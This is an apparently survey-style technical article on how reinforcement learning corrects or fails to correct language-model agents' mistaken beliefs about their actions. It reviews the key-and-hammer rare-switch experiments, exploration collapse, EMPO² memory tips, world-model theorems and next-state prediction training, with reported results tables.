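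Other corrections took much longer or never happened. On a prompt where the agent had to drop one object before picking up another, the probability of "drop" began to rise only between updates 400 and 600. When the agent was carrying a ball and was already close enough to its target, the model still gave going forward about the same probability as the correct action at the end of training. For "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball", it ended up favouring the wrong direction. It also never learned that a locked door needs a key, although 1.5 million steps allow for more than 1,100 updates. Unlocking a door takes a chain of actions of the kind described above: the agent has to find the key of the right colour, pick it up, carry it to the door and use "toggle". The average of 0.9 partly hides these failures because the agent finishes easy tasks sooner, so those tasks make up more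 of the episodes averaged.

The version with reversed turning commands seems to test a false belief more directly. Flan-T5 did worse at the very beginning, but then learned about as quickly as in the normal version. However, Carta and colleagues ran this test only on the task of going to an object, where an agent acting at random succeeds in 30% of episodes. An agent that turns the wrong way can also keep turning until it faces the object. Success remained common even though the belief was completely wrong, so the calculation would predict a quick correction.

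In the cooking game, Tan and colleagues' agent needed 10,000 samples for the tomato salad and 80,000 for the salad with lettuce. A conventional PPO agent settled on an inferior strategy in both tasks, and took more than 500,000 steps to do so in the second. Tan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the prompt, which always names the ingredients of the ordered salad. Actions involving the tomato keep a high probability even when it is out of sight, while actions involving the onion, which the prompt does not mention, have a low probability. In VirtualHome, the conventional agent learned nothing until the researchers removed all the irrelevant actions from its list. It then learned to heat the pancake but still failed at the television task.

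### A test in which the prior is known

These experiments compare models with and without useful knowledge. They can't measure how the amount of interaction needed to correct a false belief depends on the belief's strength, because nobody knows exactly what was in the text that Flan-T5 and LLaMA were trained on. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by writing the entire training corpus themselves.

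In the game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room, and two tools lie beside each obstacle. A locked chest, for example, may come with a key and a hammer. In a normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer does nothing. In a changed world, the hammer opens the chest and the key never does. Every failure produces the same response, "nothing", so the agent can't tell at first whether it was unlucky or the lock has changed.

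If a fraction $\nu$ of worlds are changed, the probability of being in one after $k$ failures with the key is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{\nu}{\nu + (1-\nu)\,0.2^k}.$$

With $\nu = 0.05$, $\pi$ is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If the agent has time for only one more attempt, the key succeeds with probability $0.8(1-\pi)$ and the hammer with probability $\pi$. The hammer is the better choice once $\pi$ exceeds $0.8/1.8$, or about 0.44, so the best strategy is to try the key twice and then switch to the hammer.

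Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models, most with 10.7 million parameters, on 9 million games in which a scripted player tried the key first and then switched to the hammer with probability $\pi(k)$. The models reproduced this behaviour closely, giving the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two.

They then trained the models further with GRPO on the same mix of worlds, so the key still worked in most games. This training made the agent more decisive, both in staying with the key and in switching to the hammer. After one failure, when the key was still the better choice, the probability of choosing the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, it rose from 56% to 77%. On held-out problems, the training closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and the best possible strategy. The model's probabilities no longer matched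 the true odds, since the reward depends only on choosing the better tool.

#### Making the switch rare

The base models in this first experiment already tried the hammer often. To strengthen the habit of using the key, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the games in the corpus with those of a second player, who switched only after four failures, too late to matter in the later training. They created seven corpora with different mixtures of the two players' games. In the mildest, 1 in 23 decisions after two failures was a switch to the hammer, and in the most extreme, 1 in 23,000 was. They trained ten base models on each corpus and ran reinforcement learning on each model once each with groups of 4, 16 and 64 attempts, for a total of 210 runs of 102,400 attempts each.

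With the mildest corpus, the agent learned to switch to the hammer in 9 of 10 runs with small groups. When the corpus showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, the agent learned it in none of the 90 runs. Training instead reduced the base model's small probability of choosing the hammer by between a quarter and a half. The reward favored the hammer, which wins 57% of the time with one attempt left after two failures, compared with about 35% for the key. But the agent hardly ever tried the hammer at that point, and it kept receiving rewards for using the key.

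The researchers tested whether the agent learned to switch to another tool after the default failed, using nine pairs of obstacle and default tool, such as the chest and the key. In 53 of the 210 runs it learned to switch for all nine pairs, in 138 it learned to for none, and in only 19 it learned to for some. In one run, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one of the obstacles during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points, because it had learned a general rule from its successes on other obstacles. This suggests that correcting each belief can take little interaction if many false beliefs have the same remedy. The false beliefs in this game share a remedy by design, whereas knowing that a cutting board takes only one item does not help an agent with a locked door.

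#### What predicted success

Which runs would learn looked like chance at first. The same base model might learn with one group size and fail with another. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict the odds from the base model alone, by estimating how many groups in the whole run would contain at least one attempt that switched in time and won. If $q_i$ is the chance that a single attempt at problem $i$ does so, $N$ is the group size and $r$ is the number of times each problem appears, the expected number of successful groups is

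$$D = \sum_i r\,\big(1 - (1-q_i)^N\big).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that a group is not a complete failure, as in the table above. Across 400 runs, the share that learned to switch followed the curve

$$P = 1 - \exp\!\big(-\exp(-5.75 + 3.47 \log_{10} D)\big),$$

which gives about 10% at 10 successful groups, 50% at 35 and 90% at 80.

Larger groups did worse on the same budget because the budget covers fewer of them, and a second success in a group adds little once the first has given the algorithm something to compare. With the mildest corpus, 9 of 10 runs learned with groups of 4 or 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. At 256 attempts per group, the budget covers only 400 problems, and with 5% of worlds changed, about 20 of them require the hammer. Even if all of those groups had contained a success, the total would have been well below 35.

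The preference for small groups may not extend to tasks where success is already fairly common. In *RAGEN*, Wang and colleagues varied the number of attempts per puzzle from 32 to 1 while keeping the total number of attempts fixed, and success on basic Sokoban puzzles stayed between 19.5% and 21.1%.

Several remedies follow from the count. One is to repeat problems, since each repetition forms a new group. Showing the same 400 problems eight times each raised the number of successful runs from 1 of 10 to all 10. Repetition worked better than the formula predicts, because the agent becomes more likely to solve a problem as it practises. With the number of groups held constant, 6 of 10 runs succeeded when each problem appeared once, and all 10 succeeded when each appeared 32 times.

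A larger budget also works. With the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, all 30 of the original runs failed, but 15 of 20 runs learned when given four or eight times as many attempts. The curve predicts 15.1, though this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers apparently included these runs among the 400 to which they fitted the curve. If the switch were ten times rarer still, a run would need about 40 times the original budget to have an even chance of learning, according to the formula.

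Continuing a failed run works better than starting again. When Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues split a fixed budget into 1, 2, 4 or 8 fresh starts, the number of seeds with at least one success was 9, 7, 5 and 3 out of 10, respectively. Each restart discards any progress the agent had made towards its first successes.

They also changed the training method in twelve ways and repeated seven of the tests under each change, for a total of 910 runs. The count of groups remained the best predictor, but the threshold changed. Lower learning rates or a simpler optimizer required two to three times as many successful groups. A strong KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to a reference model that has the mistaken belief, required about one and a half times as many. Dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation raised the threshold by about the same amount, although it gives a rare success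 more weight. Model size, from 1.3 million to 85 million parameters, had no detectable effect.

The figure of 35 is specific to this game and training method. The vocabulary has 108 tokens, the right alternative is always one of two tools lying beside the obstacle, and the study did not test PPO. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wanted to repeat the experiment with OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pretrained model with 7 billion parameters, but it won only 60% of normal-world games, and most of its losses came from replies that were not valid actions. The procedure of estimating, before training, how often the base model already succeeds in the required way may carry over to larger agents. Sampling gives this estimate easily when successes are fairly common. When they occur once in many thousands of attempts, sampling will usually find none, and one has to compute the probability from the model's scores,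 as these researchers did.

### Agents that stop exploring

An action can also become rare during training. In the collapse described earlier, which Wang and colleagues call the "Echo Trap", an agent ends up repeating the same phrases. In Bandit, the game with uncertain rewards, the agent's early responses contained varied reasoning about what the options might mean and how much reward they might give, but its later responses followed one fixed template.

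The spread of rewards among attempts at the same problem often fell well before the average reward did. In FrozenLake with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at training step 40, while the average reward collapsed at step 90. In Bandit, the spread was lowest at about step 70 and the reward peaked at step 120. When the spread is small, the attempts end in much the same way, so the agent has few differences to learn from. Once the agent has put nearly all its probability on one response, the expected gradient for any alternative is also close to zero, so a mistaken choice takes a lot of interaction to correct. Wang and colleagues observed that recovery was unlikely once gradient sizes began to spike, between steps 90 and 170 depending on the game.

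Wang and colleagues prevented the collapse in FrozenLake by keeping only the half of the problems with the most varied outcomes. Keeping 75% only delayed it from step 100 to step 140. They also dropped the KL penalty and raised PPO's upper clipping limit, and both changes increased success. The upper limit matters most for rare actions, because the usual value of 0.2 lets a 1% probability rise to only about 1.2% in a round.

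Bandit also tested the effect of misleading associations on a small scale. Its options are named after professions. In the normal version, the trader has a risky payoff and the librarian a safe one, and the reversed version swaps them. Trained agents that wrote out their reasoning scored 100% on the normal version and 68% on the reversed one. Without reasoning, they scored 81% and 56%, and the latter is not much better than guessing between two options.

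In ScienceWorld, an agent may fail because it never looks for what it needs. *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization* (Liu, Kim et al., 2026) describes a task in which the agent is instructed to focus on a red light bulb, then build a circuit to turn it on. The starting room has no red bulb, so the agent should search the other rooms, but it follows the instructions literally and tries to focus on the bulb anyway. Under GRPO, the failed episode receives a low score that doesn't indicate what went wrong. The next episode starts the same way, and the score stagnates even with further training.

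### Using notes from failed attempts

A failed episode often contains useful information that the reward does not convey. For example, an agent that has searched the kitchen and bathroom for a bulb without finding it has learned that the bulb is in neither room. Liu and colleagues' method, EMPO², uses this information by having the model write a short tip about what happened after each episode. One tip might be that the model moved between the kitchen and bathroom without finding a green wire. A program stores the tips and includes up to ten relevant ones in the prompt for some later attempts.

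The tips are meant to make successful actions more common during exploration. Suppose a tip raises the probability of the right action from 0.01 to 0.2. The share of groups of eight attempts with at least one success then rises from 8% to 83%, which gives GRPO successes to learn from. But an agent trained only in this way might depend on the tips, so for some of the episodes that used them, EMPO² removes the tips from the prompt before computing the update. If an action did well with a tip, this update makes the model more likely to choose it without one.

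These updates were unstable at first because a very unlikely token can produce an enormous gradient. Liu and colleagues solved this by ignoring tokens whose probability without tips falls below a threshold. This also limits what the method can correct, since those updates don't directly raise the probability of an action that the model would almost never take without the tip.

EMPO² also gives the agent a small bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. The bonus is $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of similar states already in a list. Attempts that all fail at the task can then receive different rewards, so the agent can still learn from them.

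All methods in the table use Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model. Reflexion keeps the model's weights fixed and gives the model its own comments on earlier attempts. Retrospex learns from a fixed collection of episodes. GiGPO is a variant of GRPO that compares actions taken in similar situations to assign credit more precisely. ScienceWorld scores range from −100 to 100, and its tests used versions of the tasks that were not in training. EMPO² was tested without access to its memory.

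| Method | ScienceWorld, average score | WebShop, success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | −61.3 | 7.8% |
| Reflexion | 17.1 | 28.8% |
| Retrospex | 33.8 | 60.4% |
| GRPO | 33.2 | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | not tested | 75.2% |
| EMPO² | 75.9 | 76.9% |

EMPO² outperformed GRPO most on tasks where the agent had to find objects and assemble them. In ScienceWorld, it scored 94.3 to GRPO's 15.1 on powering an electrical component, and 71.4 to 9.5 on testing the conductivity of an unknown substance. On some tasks it had little or no advantage. It scored 39.2 to GRPO's 42.6 on mixing paints to get a tertiary colour, and both methods still had difficulty measuring a melting point. In WebShop, where even plain GRPO succeeded two times out of three, EMPO² was less than two percentage points ahead of GiGPO, which is within the margin of error.

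These results support the view that a lack of exploration held GRPO back in ScienceWorld, but they don't show which part of EMPO² was responsible for the improvement. Liu and colleagues tested simpler versions on two tasks, and learning got worse when they removed either the updates with tips in the prompt or the updates without them. Another possible remedy is to train the model to predict what its actions will do before training it to pursue reward. This changes its beliefs about outcomes directly and belongs with the methods for prediction.

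### Correction without changing the weights

An agent can also correct itself within an episode, because the prompt now contains the evidence. In the game with the key and the hammer, the base models raised the probability they assigned to the hammer from 22% to 56% after one additional failure, with no change to their weights. They could do this because their training games had shown players switching after failures. By contrast, reinforcement learning took 100,000 attempts or more when the switch was rare.

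Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues measured the same kind of correction in OLMo-3-7B, on single decisions rather than whole games. They told the model that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time, then showed it one failure. The final version of the model switched tools 95% of the time when its initial preference for the default tool was weak and 74% of the time when it was strong. Across the nine pairs of obstacle and tool, the rank correlation between preference strength and switching was −0.97. Part of this difference existed before any failure, when the model was already less likely to choose the alternative if its preference was strong. Still, one observed failure was usually enough to change the pretrained model's choice, even when its preference was strong.

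The agent loses the correction when its prompt is cleared. This does no harm in the key game, because most chests are normal and the agent should try the key first on each one. But if a cutting board can never hold two vegetables, an agent without memory would have to rediscover this limit in every episode, and it might run out of steps in a long task with several such surprises.

Reflexion retains what an agent has learned by carrying written comments from one attempt to the next. In ScienceWorld, this raised the average score by 78 points, compared with 95 for GRPO. This small gap may be misleading because failed tasks receive negative scores there, so an agent can gain many points just by avoiding outright failure. In WebShop, Reflexion raised the success rate by 21 percentage points and GRPO raised it by 58. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the benefit of such comments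 soon levelled off because a model with fixed weights keeps collecting similar experience.

Weight updates can make an agent better at using tips it collects. Liu and colleagues took agents trained on one ScienceWorld task, gave them a different one, and let them collect tips for ten steps with their weights fixed. Across three such task changes, agents trained with EMPO² improved their scores by an average of 136%. Agents trained with GRPO, which had never practised with tips, improved in some cases and failed to adapt in others, where they sometimes scored below the untrained model. Liu and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

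## Whether reward alone teaches the model what its actions will do

With the one-item cutting board, training can correct an agent's choice of board without correcting its prediction of what would happen at an occupied one. An agent that always takes its lettuce to the free board may have learned that the lettuce can't go on the board with the tomato, or only that using free boards tends to lead to reward. It earns the same reward either way, so training on reward does not favour one over the other.

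The difference appears when no board is free. An agent that expects placing something on an occupied board to fail can work out that it should clear the tomato away first, but an agent with only the habit of using free boards has no basis for choosing what to do.

Reward could still improve predictions indirectly. The same weights produce the agent's choices and its predictions, and an agent that reasons in writing may state a prediction before it acts. If accurate predictions lead to better actions, reward will make accurate predictions more common.

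### How to measure an outcome belief

An agent's success rate is weak evidence of what it expects its actions to do. In *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Gruppi and Murugesan (2024) point to earlier agents that succeeded in text games without understanding what the words meant. An agent can win by learning which commands to give in response to which strings of text.

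Action probabilities on fixed prompts, like the eleven that Carta and colleagues tracked, show when a choice changed. But a falling probability for the occupied board fits both explanations. A better test would describe a kitchen with no free board and check whether the agent clears the occupied one. Even then, an agent that fails might predict the outcome correctly but plan badly.

Asking the model what will happen is more direct, but the answer depends on the wording, and the question itself may suggest that the obvious answer is wrong. The model also learned the game through one prompt format, and it may fall back on what it knows about real kitchens when asked in another. It may therefore answer wrongly but still have the right expectation when it acts, or answer correctly without using that expectation to choose its actions.

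Next-state prediction tests whether a model knows what its actions will do. The model receives many situations and actions, and a program compares its predictions with what the environment actually showed. The results depend heavily on how the predictions are scored. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), which studies training models to predict outcomes, used an embedding model to turn each text into a list of numbers and accepted a prediction if its numbers were close enough to those of the true observation. By this standard, untrained Qwen2.5-7B was right on 16.8% of ALFWorld transitions. Human annotators, who required everything critical to the task to be correct, accepted 11.0% on a smaller sample.

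Some of these errors occur even when the model knows the environment's rules, because it cannot know details it has not seen. In one example from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, the model has to guess what it will find on a countertop when it walks there. After training in prediction, it guessed a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The countertop had no bowl, but it did have a mug, a spatula and two dish sponges.

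An overall score can also hide a model's errors about which actions are possible. *RLVR-World* (2025), another study of prediction training, used 2,954 test transitions from text games and scored those that changed the state separately from those that didn't. A refused action, such as putting lettuce on a full board, leaves the state unchanged. A model that predicts that every action will work gets these cases wrong, however well it predicts the others, while a model that always predicts "no change" gets them all right without having learned any rules. A test for these errors therefore needs both scores.

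Researchers can also test what the model represents without relying on what it says. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a fact, such as whether the board is occupied, from the model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers can shift the activations in the direction the probe associates with an occupied board and see whether the model's action changes. Probes usually read the current state, so finding out what the model expects to happen next requires a probe trained for that purpose.

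### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument that an agent cannot be good at enough different tasks without having learned the environment's dynamics. The agent receives a goal and acts to achieve it. It sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically. The paper assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its rules don't change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other.

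A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ sub-goals, each of which might be to reach a certain state eventually or on the next step. A goal can also include alternative sequences, in which case completing any one of them counts as success. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance, where $\delta$ is the agent's failure rate.

Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of such an agent contains enough information to estimate every transition probability. They do this by offering the agent bets. Suppose a key opens a chest 80% of the time, and the chest locks itself again after each attempt. The agent wins if it presses a red button and then at most $k$ of its next ten attempts succeed, or if it presses a blue button and then more than $k$ succeed. With $k = 7$, the blue bet wins 68% of the time, so a good agent presses blue. With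 $k = 8$, the blue bet wins only 38% of the time, so the agent should press red. An observer who sees the agent switch between 7 and 8 can infer from its choices alone that the key works about 80% of the time. A longer series of attempts gives a finer estimate.

If $P$ is the true probability of a transition and $\hat{P}$ the estimate recovered from the policy, then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

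With a failure rate of 10% and goals of up to 101 sub-goals, the estimate for the key is off by at most 0.06. The bound is zero for transitions that always or never happen, which would include the rule about cutting boards. Relative to the true probability, it is much looser for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.1%, the estimate from the same agent's policy may be off by almost 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the true value. Short goals also provide little information about chance outcomes. With even odds and only two sub-goals, the bound is 0.75, but an estimate of a probability of 0.5 cannot be off by more than 0.5 anyway.

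The result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that even if an agent is optimal at every next-step goal, its policy cannot be used to bound any individual transition probability. The agent's choice shows at most that no other action is more likely to work, and the chosen action could still have any probability of success.

They also tested the recovery method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions. The recovered dynamics were still fairly accurate on average, and the error fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

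Language-model agents usually sample their actions from a distribution, and text games hide part of the state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For an agent that randomizes, the extended result applies only if its failure rate is below one half. Cifuentes also shows that competence at goals with two alternatives is enough for the result to hold.

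#### An agent trained on one kind of task

An agent trained on salads doesn't meet the condition of variety. Two kitchens might differ only in what happens when an agent holding lettuce tries to use a full board. In one, the agent keeps the lettuce in its hand, and in the other, the lettuce falls on the floor. Using the free board is the best choice in both kitchens, so the same policy is optimal in both, and nobody could tell from it which kitchen the agent was trained in. The best behaviour would differ only if some goal depended on the rule, such as getting lettuce onto the floor.

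The proof relies on such odd goals, in which the agent has to repeat an action and have it fail a set number of times. It needs only a small set of them, but household benchmarks don't include any. ALFWorld's tasks, for example, are all sensible chores. Some games also break the condition that every state be reachable from every other, since an agent that falls into a hole in FrozenLake can't climb out.

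An agent that satisfied all the conditions might still give the wrong answer about the lettuce. The theorem concerns what an observer can infer from the agent's choices across many goals. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not establish how the agent uses this information or what the agent knows. It also does not show where the information came from, and a pretrained language model may have had much of it before receiving any reward.

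### Reward and hidden state in small networks

Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, measured reward and internal knowledge separately in tasks where the agent has to track a hidden state. Each task is a small machine that moves between states as it reads symbols. In the simplest one, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The agent chooses about half of the symbols, the rest are random, and it earns a reward only if the final count is even. The agent sees every symbol but never the state, so it has to track the state by applying the machine's transition rule after each symbol. A probe for the current state therefore also provides some evidence about whether the agent has learned the dynamics.

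Allchin trained small recurrent networks with PPO on 153 randomly generated machines. A separate supervised test confirmed that the networks could represent the states. On 106 of the machines, however, a probe for the machine's state achieved less than half of the possible improvement over always guessing the most common state. The agents mostly did badly on these machines too, with a median reward of 48% of the best achievable, and they reached 85% on only 2 of the 106.

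High reward without knowledge of the state was therefore rare. In a counting task with a weaker training algorithm, reward and knowledge of the state rose together. Five times as much training raised the reward from 51% to 95% of the optimum, and the probe went from 2 to 34 percentage points better than guessing.

More often, the agent represented the machine's state but did not control the machine well. On 21 of the 153 machines, the probe recovered the state but the agent earned less than 85% of the achievable reward. In another task, which required the sequence to end in 1000, the probe beat guessing by 62 points while the agent earned 41% of the optimal reward.

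These results suggest that reward teaches an agent what it needs to know to earn reward, provided that training succeeds. But Allchin's agents had to know the state to do well, while a cook can do well without knowing what happens on a full cutting board, so the results are less encouraging for that example than they look.

Allchin also ran a preliminary version with language models, which acted without written reasoning, and presents it as a feasibility check. On one counting task, PPO failed to raise the reward of Qwen2.5-3B, and the probe was about as accurate after training as before. On another, five of six runs came close to the best achievable reward and then fell back. The probe had little room to improve there, because it read the state correctly 87% of the time before training, compared with 14% by chance. In two runs where the reward collapsed to below that of random play, a probe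 could still read the state well, so training had drastically changed the model's behaviour while leaving much of this knowledge in place.

### New facts and the limits of reward

*SE-BENCH* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a harsher result on whether reward can put new facts into a model's weights. This programming benchmark gives meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a popular Python library for numerical work, so the function that computes an average becomes "kocito". The model has to solve easy programming problems with the renamed library and without its manual. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, solved none of them before training. With the relevant pages of the manual in its prompt and 64 attempts at each problem, it solved 85% of those that need one function.

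During training, the model wrote its solutions with the manual in the prompt. The researchers then removed the manual before updating the weights, so the model had to learn to produce the names from memory. The results below are for new problems.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Problems needing one function | Problems needing several |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, on correct solutions | 39.6% | 11.6% |
| GRPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
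| Supervised, then GRPO | 54.4% | 17.9% |

GRPO alone also scored zero with four other models of up to 30 billion parameters. Supervised training also scored zero when the manual stayed in the prompt during the updates, presumably because the model could copy the names without learning them.

To find the cause, Yuan and colleagues first made reinforcement learning as similar as possible to supervised training, which brought the one-function score to 51.0%. They then restored the usual parts of reinforcement learning one at a time. A smaller learning rate lowered the score to 31.7%, and restoring either PPO's clipping or GRPO's advantages reduced it to zero. Their explanation is that a new name needs a large rise in probability, which clipping prevents, and that negative advantages erase weak associations before they become established. They leave the exact mechanism open.

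Reinforcement learning did help once supervised training had taught the model some of the names. Yuan and colleagues examined 100 failed solutions from before reinforcement learning and 100 from after it. The share of failures in which the model called a nonexistent array method fell from 37% to 10%. Invented function names and incorrect arguments declined little. In one example, the model first called a nonexistent "sum" method on an array, then used Python's own sum function after reinforcement learning. Yuan and colleagues conclude that it had learned that the method doesn't exist. But the model would write the same code if it had merely learned to avoid a call that tends to fail.

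The zeros on this benchmark don't carry over directly to text games. A model has practically no chance of producing "kocito" unprompted, but it can easily say that a board won't accept a lettuce. The benchmark's facts come from a manual, while a player discovers a game's rules by acting and seeing the result. Yuan and colleagues list the single-turn design of their training methods as a limitation. EMPO², which also removes helpful text before an update, succeeded in ScienceWorld, but its tips pointed to actions that the model could already produce. The benchmark is best read as an extreme case of the rare-action problem. Its results suggest that reward is unlikely to teach a model an arbitrary fact that it almost never expresses, but they leave open whether reward can shift the balance between two predictions to which the model already gives a reasonable probability.

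### The missing comparison

The obvious experiment would test a model's next-state predictions in a text game before and after training it on task reward alone. A brief search found no such study. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* came close. It includes a model trained with GRPO on task reward only, whose success rate in ALFWorld rose from 13.0% to 81.0%. It also describes a test of next-state prediction on 512 unseen transitions, but reports results only for the untrained model and the one trained to predict next states. Testing the reward-only model on the same transitions would have shown whether its predictions improved along with its play.

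Indirect evidence suggests that training with reward can make a model's predictions worse. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compares base language models with versions adapted for dialogue, particularly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. The adapted models were consistently worse at predicting text, and further training on text did not fully restore the ability. However, these models were predicting ordinary text, not the results of actions. An agent trained in a kitchen could become worse at predicting text while becoming better at predicting what its actions there will do.

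### Agents that have predictions and don't use them

Accurate predictions would not guarantee good choices either. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulator in which they could try an action before taking it. The agents were nine GPT, Llama and Qwen models that accept images as well as text. Their tasks included FrozenLake, Sokoban, navigating a three-dimensional scene, and moving objects with a robot arm. In these tasks, the simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were accurate.

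Most of the models did worse on average when they had access to the simulator, by as much as 5%. The GPT-5 family was the exception. Some agents used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and agents misused its predictions about 15% of the time. The Llama models consulted the simulator most often but gained little. Larger GPT models used it less than smaller ones.

Qian and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to agents' trouble deciding when to simulate, interpreting the result and using it in later reasoning. A correct prediction may not be enough. In Sokoban, for example, the simulator can show that a push will leave a box in a corner, but the agent still has to recognize that the box will be stuck there. GPT-5 solved only 6% of the Sokoban tasks without the simulator, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

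These agents had not been trained to use the simulator, and its predictions came from outside the model. Predictions stored in a model's own weights might influence its choices more readily, but this isn't guaranteed. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on next states slightly lowered an agent's success at first and helped only after reinforcement learning on the task.

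## Training the agent to predict what its actions will do

After every action, the environment returns an observation that shows what the action did. If an agent tries to put its lettuce on the occupied cutting board, the next description shows the lettuce still in its hand. In training on reward alone, the model reads this text before its next choice but never has to predict it. Several recent methods add that requirement, most of them with a loss of the form

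$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t),$$

where $o_{t+1}$ is the observation that actually followed. The more probability the model gave to what happened, the lower the loss, whether or not the episode succeeded.

In principle, this loss can correct a false belief much faster than reward can, because the environment supplies the right answer every time. Suppose the lettuce stays in the agent's hand, but the model gave that outcome a probability of only 1%. If the outcome is treated as a single choice with one logit per possibility, the gradient of the true outcome's log-probability with respect to its logit is $1-p$, or 0.99. When reward has to strengthen an equally unlikely action, the expected gradient is only 0.0099.

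The agent still has to try an action to learn what it does. If it wrongly expects the action to fail, it may never take it, and its episodes will then contain no evidence to correct that belief.

### Fine-tuning on true states before reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues call their method SPA, for Self-Experience Agent. The untrained model first plays the game. At each turn it writes down the current state, a plan, the state it expects after its moves, and then the moves. A program overwrites the two stated beliefs with the true states from the game and leaves the plan and the moves as they were. If the model expected a push to land a box on its target but a wall was in the way, the corrected text shows the box where it really ended up. The researchers then fine-tune the model on 1,280 of these samples with a next-token loss:

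$$\mathcal{L}_{W}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\sum_i M_i}\sum_i M_i \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

Here $x_i$ is a token of the text, and $M_i$ is 1 for tokens in the model's reasoning and answer and 0 for all other tokens. The agent then trains with PPO on task reward for 1,000 steps.

The predicted state comes before the moves in the text, and one answer may contain several moves. The model therefore learns to predict the state its own plans will produce, which is not quite the same as learning the result of any given action. Chen and colleagues use the fine-tuned model only as a starting point for reinforcement learning, not as a simulator.

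SPA also changes the agent's input by adding the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to the grid of symbols. This reduces the perplexity of Sokoban descriptions from 163.9 to 19.6. The table shows the effects of the two changes separately for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The Sudoku puzzles are 4-by-4 grids with six empty cells.

| Training | Sokoban | FrozenLake | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3% | 17.2% | 1.6% |
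| PPO | 25.6% | 22.1% | 0.0% |
| PPO with coordinates | 52.7% | 27.6% | 39.1% |
| SPA (coordinates, prediction training, PPO) | 59.8% | 70.9% | 59.6% |

In Sokoban, the coordinates account for 27 of the 34 points that SPA gains over plain PPO, so the agent's main problem there was reading the board. In FrozenLake, prediction training accounts for 43 of the 49 points. Prediction training also helps without coordinates, raising success in Sokoban from 25.6% to 36.3%.

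SPA also increased the range of puzzles the agent could solve. After plain PPO, the share of Sokoban puzzles that the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 47% to 34%, although its average success rate rose. With SPA, the share was 70%.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the content of the predictions mattered. When they replaced the states in the fine-tuning text with a placeholder, the fine-tuning did not improve the later reinforcement learning. When they kept the model's own mistaken states, success in Sokoban ended at 39.2%, below the 52.7% that the agent reached without fine-tuning. With correct states, one epoch of fine-tuning led to 29.2%, also below that baseline, and five epochs led to 59.8%. Five epochs on samples from random moves led to 20.2%, but those samples also replaced every plan with the same fixed sentence, so the random moves may not explain the low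 score. All these figures come from single runs.

The agent's predictions never became very accurate, but the share that matched what happened rose from 31.9% just after fine-tuning to 46.6% during PPO. This is weak evidence that task reward can improve predictions when the model writes them as part of its reasoning. However, the agent was choosing different moves by then, so it may have been in positions that were easier to predict.

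### Trying actions that the expert did not take

SPA needs the true state from the game's program, which a website or a real kitchen doesn't provide. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses only the next observation, but it starts from an expert's episodes. In each situation the expert encountered, a program tries other actions and records what follows. In ALFWorld, it tried eight other permitted actions, chosen at random, at each of 21,031 expert steps. Together with the expert's own actions, this gave 189,279 examples.

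In one of these examples, the task is to put two books on a bed, and the agent is at a desk with three books on it. The expert takes a book. One of the alternative actions is to examine a drawer, which produces "Nothing happens". The expert's own episodes would not include such failures. Choosing actions at random also covers actions that the model wrongly predicts will fail.

The model first learns to predict all the recorded outcomes, using the loss given at the start of this section, and then learns to imitate the expert's actions. In WebShop, it predicts a short summary of the next page instead of the page itself. Zhang and colleagues then trained each model with GRPO on task reward and obtained the following success rates.

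| Environment and model | GRPO only | Imitation, then GRPO | Prediction and imitation, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% | 92.2% | 97.7% |
| ALFWorld, Qwen2.5-7B | 77.6% | 91.4% | 96.9% |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.9% | 82.0% | 92.2% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8% | 84.4% | 91.4% |
| WebShop, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 80.5% | 91.4% |

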